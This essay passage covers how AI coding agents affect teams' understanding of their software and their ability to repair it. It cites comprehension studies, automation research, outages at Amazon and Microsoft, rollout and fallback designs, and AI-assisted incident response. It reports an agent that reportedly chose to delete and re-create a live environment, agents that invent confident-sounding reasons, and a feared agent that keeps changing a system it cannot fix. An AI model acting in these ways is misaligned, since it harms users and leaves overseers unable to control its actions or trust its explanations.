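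The other case is a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time since the design stage. They relied on the annotated code and their own knowledge, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documents and guidance from the producer, but regularly had problems that the first group could easily solve.

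These are only two stories, partly second-hand, and neither compares a well-documented program with a badly documented one. But they resemble Anthropic's API migration, where engineers knew how the service was supposed to develop and so rejected a fix that matched the old output.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice its death only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considers it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and would rather let a new team throw the code away and solve the problem afresh. Spolsky agrees that a team can lose valuable knowledge, but he advises keeping the old code because he thinks much of that knowledge survives in it.

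### Old COBOL and missing developers

Many banks and governments still run programs in COBOL, a business language from 1959, long after the original programmers retired. In April 2020, when unemployment claims soared, the governor of New Jersey publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, because the state's benefits system ran on mainframes some 40 years old. The historian Mar Hicks argued in *Built to Last* (2020) that the COBOL part of the system, which looks like a dead program in Naur's sense, had kept working, and that the trouble was in the newer website where people filed claims.

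A program can also last for decades. The US tax agency's main file of individual taxpayers dates from the 1960s, and programmers still update the software around it when tax law changes. Generations of maintainers have evidently passed on enough of the theory, which is how Naur says a program stays alive.

The best figures on losing key people come from open-source projects. In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. All the main developers had left 315 of them, and 128 of those, or 41 per cent, survived because new people took over. These figures don't settle whether Naur was right, because many of the newcomers had probably used the software for years or could still write to its original developers, and developers also leave projects that people have stopped wanting. In one large company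 project, Mockus found in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects* (2010) that recent departures went along with more faults reported by customers.

In all of these cases, somebody had the theory first and then left. When agents write the code, there may be nobody who has the theory, even at the start.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial, offers some evidence on how much people learn when AI helps them write code. The participants were 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write full solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

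In two early pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it. The researchers switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that this had stopped.

The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. It lowered quiz scores. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without, but the paper's gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is nearer 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to do it.

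People used the assistant in very different ways:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39 per cent |
| asked questions at first, then let it write | 4 | 22 minutes | 35 per cent |
| had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24 per cent |
| asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65 per cent |
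| asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68 per cent |
| had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86 per cent |

The first and last rows are the most interesting to compare, because both groups let the assistant write the code. The two people in the last row spent four or five minutes longer and scored more than twice as high on the quiz. But two people is a very small sample, and they chose to work this way themselves. Curious programmers may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of understanding to be greater with coding agents, because users don't have to think about what to ask.

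### How well do people know code they didn't type?

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 computer science students knew a particular program, which is different from learning a library. Each student built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it, and extended the game without an agent.

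Students who used the agent built better games in less time but understood their code much less well. Their advantage largely disappeared when they had to extend the games themselves. Among students whose games started out equally good, those who had used the agent tended to do worse at extending them. The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew little web programming produced games as accurate as everyone else's but understood the code less well than more skilled students did.

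Students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78 per cent on the questions, compared with 62 per cent for those who let changes through automatically, but they also knew more about web programming to begin with. They still scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves. Even so, most students who used the agent preferred it.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small function by hand and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted faults in both functions and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the faults.

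| Code | Time to write | Time searching | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 2 min 3 s | 88.5 per cent |
| written with the model | 14 min 31 s | 2 min 33 s | 80.0 per cent |
| never seen before | – | 4 min 8 s | 66.9 per cent |

These results are fairly encouraging for AI. Using the model saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching each time a developer returned to the code, so they would have to return about 20 times before losing the time they had saved. People also knew the code they had written with the model much better than code they had never seen. But they missed 20 per cent of the faults instead of 11.5 per cent, and a missed fault can take far more than ten minutes to deal with. One participant recalled thinking that the work was done once the tests passed, and that any problems could be left for later.

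The functions were tiny, and participants went back to them within the same session. The results for larger programs are less clear. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they worked faster and their code passed more tests, but their understanding of the application didn't improve significantly. You might have expected some improvement anyway, because they had already spent half an hour in the codebase before using Copilot. The students who understood the application best went back to inspect what they had just written 4.7 times as often as the others. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

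The sessions in these experiments lasted about two hours at most, so none followed one team working on one codebase for months. Only Balepur and colleagues tested a coding agent that edited files, and both their group and Oertel's leave long-term effects to later research. The experiments are good evidence that people learn less about code they don't write, but they can't show how much a team will know about a million-line system after two years, when even people who wrote all the code themselves would have forgotten much of it.

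### Cognitive debt

The closest thing to a longer observation is an anecdote from Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, who taught a course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

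In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. The name comes from technical debt, a term from the 1990s for messy code that saves time now but makes later changes harder. Storey adds intent debt, the lack of any written record of what the system is for and why it was built the way it was. Agents may well reduce technical debt by cleaning up code while cognitive and intent debt grow. Other researchers use "cognitive debt" for what happens to one person's knowledge or thinking. In Storey's sense, a team has little cognitive debt if each important part of the system has somebody who understands it.

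Cognitive debt is hard to notice because the code works and the tests pass. The signs Storey lists are mostly in how people behave: they put off changing parts of the system, newcomers take a long time to become useful, and team members lose track of who knows what. A change that does something its author didn't expect is a particularly strong sign, because it shows that the author misunderstood the system.

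*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 articles and posts, mostly by practitioners, and finds similar complaints. One writer described a ten-minute fix that became "a four-hour forensic investigation" because nobody understood the system. The review shows that working programmers recognise the problem, but by design, it doesn't measure how common each complaint is, and people who have had no trouble are less likely to write about cognitive debt.

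### Does anyone still need to know the code?

Losing understanding of the code is a problem only if the team later needs that understanding, which may never happen if agents can always explain and change the code.

Part of this argument is that nobody understood large systems before agents either. Storey agrees that software has never required any one person to understand all of it. But ten programmers who each know a different tenth of a system know all of it between them. If they each direct agents across the whole system instead, there may be large parts that none of them knows.

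An agent can also read an unfamiliar file in seconds and answer questions about it at any hour. Naur would reply that the agent has only the text, and that nobody can recover the theory from text. Yet agents attempt something like this whenever they start a session with no memory of the last, as Carlini's did, and they still make useful changes. Naur argued that rules can't capture the theory, but language models don't work from a list of rules, so his argument may not apply to them. His compiler example is still a warning, because the second group's patches would probably have worked too, and only people who knew the design could see the damage. OpenAI's engineers, for instance, had to keep cleaning up after agents that copied poor patterns.

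*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a recurring claim that the usual rules for keeping code readable matter less once people stop reading it. The study reports that agents do somewhat better on individual tasks in cleaner code, but leaves open whether these improvements add up over years.

### Fifteen minutes to replace a library

The most ambitious version of the argument is that written instructions can replace knowledge of the code. Shafique and colleagues tried maintaining their ten Linux utilities with the specifications, tests and agent instructions that had produced them. Their version of `ptx`, which makes word indexes, used an old library for matching text patterns that could exhaust a computer's memory. They gave an agent the same instructions as before and asked it to replace the library with RE2, which is designed to avoid this problem.

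The agent finished in about 15 minutes. Most functions of the old library had a direct equivalent in the new one, and the agent adjusted some settings to keep the program's behaviour the same. It also noticed that two of `ptx`'s options need a style of pattern that RE2 doesn't support, and asked a person what to do.

Shafique and colleagues conclude that when a team hands over such instructions along with the code, future maintainers "will not require knowledge of the code structure and internal functionality". Their one experiment can't support that conclusion. `ptx` is a program of about 1,600 lines, and replacing one library with another of the same kind is a well-defined job. The people supervising the agent had built the program themselves, so the experiment didn't test newcomers. It also didn't compare the agent with one that had only the code, which might have done just as well, or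 test a long series of changes like the one that degraded Naur's compiler.

The agent left somebody else to decide whether to drop the two options, keep the old library for them or translate the patterns. That decision requires knowing who uses `ptx` and for what, but not necessarily knowing its code. The researchers call the experiment small and simple, but it is a good sign that agents can do routine maintenance and recognise at least some decisions that aren't theirs to make.

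### Can a newcomer check an agent's explanation?

*Programming by Chat* (2026), which analyses 11,579 real sessions with AI coding assistants, describes how developers now ask the assistant what the code does instead of reading it. When something fails, they often type little more than "still not working" and leave the diagnosis to the assistant. They also ask it to check the result. The study warns that developers may then rely on the assistant alone to determine what the code does and whether it is right.

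Whether a person can check an explanation depends on the claims in it. Suppose a new programmer at the library asks an agent about the free week in December, and the agent gives three answers, the last of which is a guess.

| The agent's answer | How a newcomer could check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| books returned that week incur no late fee | run the program on dates in and around that week | dates nobody tried |
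| no other part of the system depends on this | remove the rule from a copy and run all the tests | uses that no test covers |
| the fee is zero because the library is closed then | ask the staff, or look for a written decision | everything, if nobody remembers |

The first answer describes behaviour, which a newcomer can check without understanding any code. The last gives a reason, which isn't in the code. The true reason was a head librarian's promise, but "closed for the holidays" sounds just as likely. If the library later decides to open that week, a programmer who believed the holiday explanation would remove the rule and charge people who had been told they wouldn't pay. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner who complained that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which is worse than admitting ignorance.

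A newcomer also can't easily see what an explanation leaves out. They can test every statement in it and still not know that the fee depends on a second file the agent never mentioned. A second agent may find the omission, unless it makes the same mistake. So people can check much of what an agent tells them, but they need some knowledge of the system to choose good questions. They can build that knowledge by testing the agent's statements, which teaches them more than reading the statements and believing them.

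### Ways to keep understanding

The reasons for a decision are the hardest thing to recover, so teams can write them down when they make it. An architectural decision record is a short note of what a team decided, why, and what it rejected. One sentence written in 2014 would have settled the question of the free week. Agents can use these records too. But a record helps only people who read it, and as Storey observes, a project can have well-documented goals and still have a team that doesn't understand it.

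*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype tool that tries to deal with this. Someone builds a guided tour of a system, linking a user's need to the design decision, code and tests that came from it. AI suggests stops and looks for ones that have gone out of date, while people check the links and write the story. The paper demonstrates this with a tour of the tool's own code.

A simpler design leaves people less to understand. If any of 100 modules can affect any other, 4,950 pairs might interact. If each module may use only three others, there are at most 300 direct connections, and automatic checks can reject code that adds more. Tavantzis and colleagues describe one approach in which people write the interfaces and agents fill in the rest, so people at least know how the parts fit together. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood an agent's code better when it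 was shorter and had fewer comments, though only 27 students used the agent.

Storey (2026) suggests that teams might also require at least one person to understand each AI-generated change before it ships. Some practitioners have their agent quiz them about the code and refuse to save it until they can explain it. There is some evidence from psychology that this could work. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments in which people who relied on an outside aid remembered less afterwards, but the effect almost disappeared when they knew a memory test was coming.

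But the rule brings back the limit of human reading speed. At 400 lines an hour, keeping up with OpenAI's internal product would have taken about three people reading full-time, from a team of three to seven. A team could apply the rule only where a mistake would be serious, such as in payments or deleting data, but it would then have to accept that nobody really knows the rest of the code.

Teams can also ask people to predict what the code will do before they look or ask an agent. A programmer about to raise the library's daily fee might write down that two tests will fail and that the fee for a book 60 days late won't change, because it is already at the limit. Then they run the program. Finding out that a prediction is wrong takes a few minutes and shows them which part of the system they have misunderstood.

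In February, Storey (2026) was still asking readers which practices work in real teams, and Tavantzis and colleagues mostly collected proposals, not measurements. Teams could get measurements with little effort by having programmers predict what changes to the code will do. If a team's programmers are right about 18 of 20 changes one spring and 11 of 20 the next, their understanding of the system is declining, even if every test still passes.

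## Can people run and repair a system they do not understand?

A team can go for months without needing to understand its software, as long as nothing unusual happens. When something unusual does happen, someone has to find the cause while users wait. Bainbridge (1983) explains in *Ironies of Automation* why automation leaves people badly prepared to do that. The paper is mainly about industrial plant operators, with some examples from aircraft, but engineers have since applied its argument to software.

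### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

Designers who distrust operators automate every task they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But automation removes the practice they need to do this well.

An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and keeps correcting. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may be a beginner again, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Unused knowledge also fades. Bainbridge reports a concern that early automated systems relied on the skills of people who had once run the plants by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

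Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Having operators watch constantly wouldn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

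The better the automation works, the less practice people get. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

### Sixteen pilots without their usual help

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) measured some of these effects in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* by putting 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and taking away different parts of the automation.

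The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, though only two ever practised with all the aids switched off. They did much worse when they had to keep track of the route without the flight computer. Only one pilot flew the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three flew below the minimum safe height for the approach.

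The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would normally warn the crew.

| Failure | Pilots who noticed | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| all airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

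Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many were slow to work out what it was or to act on it. Those who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand, so it can't show how much skill these 16 had lost because of automation. But its findings fit earlier research in which hand-eye skills survived months without practice and mental skills did not.

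Repairing software depends almost entirely on mental skills, so the pilots' worse results, which were in those skills, are the relevant ones. The pilots had also all once learned to navigate by hand, whereas an engineer running a system that agents built may never have worked on its code. One big advantage of software over an aircraft is that the team can often switch it off or go back to an earlier version while they work out what to do.

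People can sometimes give up an old skill without much harm. A talk published by InfoQ applies Bainbridge's argument to software and points out that compilers are also automation, and that few programmers still write the processor's instructions themselves. But compilers have fixed rules and very many users to find their faults, and a company's billing system has neither.

### Outages linked to agents

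*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large companies in the US and Britain. 81 per cent said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months, and respondents said 35 per cent of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging tools, and some of the incidents linked to AI could have happened without it.

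The cause of an individual failure can be hard to establish, as several cases at Amazon show. In December 2025 AWS, the company's cloud division, had a 13-hour outage, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, in the form of a role with the wrong permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It added that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

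Amazon's shopping site then had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In the longest, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed this to "a software code deployment". Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the phrase before managers met to discuss the incidents.

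Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and none involved AI-written code. In the one that did involve AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company updated its guidance in response.

The two sides also disagree about sign-off rules. Fortune describes a reported plan to make more senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV reports a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 critical systems that requires engineers to get two reviews and document each change. Amazon's denial and NDTV's report could both be true if the new rule covers every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

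If Amazon's account is right, agents contributed to these outages through the permissions they had and the advice they gave, so reading agent-written code more carefully would not have prevented either outage.

Software also fails when AI agents are not involved. In November 2026, Microsoft's email and meeting services went down for much of a day. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026). The company had shipped the faulty code in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months before a certain kind of load made servers lock up.

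### "Nobody owns it anymore except us"

At OpenAI, agents have changed who has to deal with failures. Emma Tang, who leads the team that runs the data systems behind ChatGPT and Codex, told the technology publication Every that the number of proposed changes has risen five- to tenfold in a year. Many come from people who don't know the tools their code uses. When that code breaks, the author often can't help, and Tang says her team is the only one left responsible for it.

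The team now writes instructions to teach Codex the team's standards, and an automatic reviewer checks each change. On a related team that maintains OpenAI's data analysis agent, people still look at every change, and more than a dozen extra agents may review the largest ones. Tang doubts that anyone has a complete solution.

Venkat Venkataramani, who runs OpenAI's applied infrastructure, expects far more code and wants about ten successive filters to catch faults. If each filter independently stopped half of the bad changes, only one in 1,024 would get through, which would more than offset a hundredfold increase in code. But agents would do most of the filtering, and they often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would probably be much smaller.

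### Releasing a change gradually

A team that doesn't know how the code works can still limit the damage from a bad change by releasing it gradually. Only some machines or users get the new version at first, and the team compares their error rates with everyone else's. If the new version breaks one request in ten but only 5 per cent of users have it, about one request in 200 fails overall.

paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, describes how companies do this. Amazon starts with one machine, moves on to a small region and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. Vercel, which hosts websites, spends six hours at each of four stages. The payments company Stripe released its main services 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases because they failed a check, although it hasn't said how many were false alarms.

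The method works only if the fault shows up in time in something the team measures. Six hours at 5 per cent would not have caught Microsoft's bug, which took months to appear. In early 2026, three changes to Claude Code made its answers worse but passed Anthropic's tests. The company traced the problem after weeks of complaints from users.

Gradual release also gets harder when changes come quickly. If a team starts a new release every hour and each takes a day to roll out, 24 will be under way at once, and an increase in errors could come from any of them.

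### When there is nothing to go back to

If a release goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous version. This is often the fastest repair because nobody has to find the fault first. But it works only if the old version is still compatible with the data and other systems it uses.

Suppose the library's new fee system saves space by deleting each return date after calculating the fee. A week later, the staff discover that the fees are wrong. Restoring the old program doesn't help, because it needs the deleted dates to recalculate the fees. paddo recommends adding the new way of storing data before removing the old one, and keeping both until the team is sure.

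Rolling back also can't unsend an email or return money that has left an account. The team has to correct those effects separately, ideally with code it wrote in advance. Other systems may depend on the new version by then. If the library's website already reads fees in the new format, restoring the old fee program could break the website.

Sometimes there is no good version to restore. The code that broke Microsoft's service was three months old, so the last version without the fault also lacked three months of other repairs. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how agents make this problem worse at Google, where dozens of changes may follow the faulty one before anybody notices it. Restoring the earlier version would undo all of them, including security fixes. The paper favors switches that turn off a single feature, and agents that quickly write a targeted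 repair. A switch helps only if engineers built it in advance, since adding one during an outage means releasing new code.

### Keeping a failure small

Engineers can also divide a system into parts that fail separately. The library could run its catalogue and its fee system on different machines with different permissions, so that a fault in one can't stop the other or change its records. Amazon acknowledged that this kind of protection had failed in March, when one team's error had "broader impact than it should have".

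Separate parts of a system usually still depend on something in common. In October 2025, two copies of an AWS automation program interfered with each other and deleted the network address of a major database service. The database was down for nearly three hours, but other services that relied on it had trouble for about fourteen, according to paddo. Engineers had to restore the address by hand.

People can also set limits and have a program alert them when the system crosses one. The library might set an alarm for any fee that is negative or above ten dollars, or for a daily total that is double the usual amount. Staff can choose these limits without reading any code, but the alarms can't catch a fault that stays within them, such as charging everyone 25 cents too much. Google partly fills this gap with a program that groups user complaints and looks for signs of an outage. The program has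 caught problems that Google's other monitoring missed.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design called Simplex, in which a simple program stands by to take over from a complicated one. People need to understand only the simple program and the rule for switching to it. Suppose agents have written software that drives a train and saves energy in ways nobody fully understands. Simplex would work like this:

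1. Engineers write a second controller that only applies the brakes, and prove or thoroughly test that it works.
2. They calculate the situations from which this controller can always stop the train before a red signal.
3. A small monitoring program checks the train's speed and position at regular intervals.
4. If the train would still be able to stop after any command the complicated software might give before the next check, that software stays in control.
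5. Otherwise the monitor hands control to the simple controller at once. The complicated software can take over again when the train is safely back within the limits.

If the train is moving at speed *v*, can accelerate at up to *b* and brake at *a*, and the monitor checks it every *T* seconds, the distance to the signal must be at least

*vT* + *bT*²/2 + (*v* + *bT*)² / (2*a*).

The first two terms are the distance the train could cover before the next check, and the last is its braking distance after that. If the train is moving at 20 metres a second, can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and is checked every second, the total is about 230 metres. The train would need 200 metres to stop if it braked immediately, so the monitor has to act about 30 metres early.

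Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight control software and a simpler backup based on the control rules of the older 747.

The calculation depends on its assumptions. If wet rails halve the braking, the train needs about 440 metres and passes the signal. A faulty speed sensor could give both controllers the wrong speed. The design also needs a safe range that engineers can define and a backup that can always return the system to it, so it suits trains and power equipment much better than a payment service, which can do harm by paying a normal amount to the wrong person.

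### When agents also do the repairs

A company could avoid some of these problems by having agents repair the system as well, and agents are often very fast. Every describes how a coding agent on an OpenAI researcher's laptop found one night that a data export had failed. It diagnosed the problem, tried several approaches and had the data ready by morning, without waking the engineer on call.

In a controlled comparison at Google, giving engineers a cause suggested by AI reduced the average time to contain an incident by 10 per cent, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Displays that AI assembles for each incident reduced that time by about 44 per cent where Google used them. Google also has an agent that repairs minor faults by itself and asks a person to approve critical actions.

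Alex Palcuie, who keeps Claude running at Anthropic, found early in 2026 that agents were much better at gathering evidence than at judging causes. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes a burst of server errors on New Year's Eve that he would have reported as an ordinary bug. Claude traced the errors to about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images, then found about 4,000 accounts that looked like part of the same fraud.

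But Claude kept misreading another kind of failure. Anthropic's servers store work they have already done on a conversation. If they lose that work, they have to repeat it, which makes traffic appear to double. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had grown and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A new engineer who trusted the advice would have looked for the fault in the wrong place. Newer models may well do better.

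In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) worries that an agent might keep trying to fix a fault it can't fix. People would then join late and have to deal with both the original problem and the agent's changes, perhaps while it was still making more. Google's precautions address part of this. A separate program checks each repair before an agent can carry it out, and engineers can stop every agent at once with a "Red Button", though people must still work out what has happened.

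Engineers will probably also get less practice. InfoQ (2026) reports a discussion of what it calls the Leftover Principle, in which agents handle routine failures and leave people the strangest ones. Great Circle (2026) expects engineers to first lose touch with the current state of their systems and later lose their general skill at finding faults. Palcuie has the same worry about junior engineers, who used to learn on easy incidents.

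Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree, and call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially. They want engineers to design the limits within which agents work. That is sensible for routine repairs, which nobody needs to do by hand. But Google's agent still passes a fault to a person when it can't find the cause, and that person will need those manual skills.

A company that relies on agents for repairs also needs a plan for when those agents are unavailable. Palcuie's job includes fixing Claude when Claude itself is down. Other companies could lose their software and their repair agent in the same outage if both run in the same data centre.

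Some regular practice would take fairly little time. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If AI cuts the average repair from 100 minutes to 56, and engineers handle every tenth incident without it, the average rises only to about 60 minutes. A team would choose minor incidents to handle without AI, and practise serious ones on a copy of the system.

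The results for the pilots suggest that such drills should include faults the engineers haven't seen. Participants should work without an agent's help, and at least some should be newcomers. They would have to restore the service and any damaged data within the time users can tolerate, and show that they can stop the agents. If a manual procedure exists, someone who didn't write it should follow it. A team that passes one such drill every month for a year has good reason for some confidence, though 12 successes can't rule out failure in about one real emergency in five.
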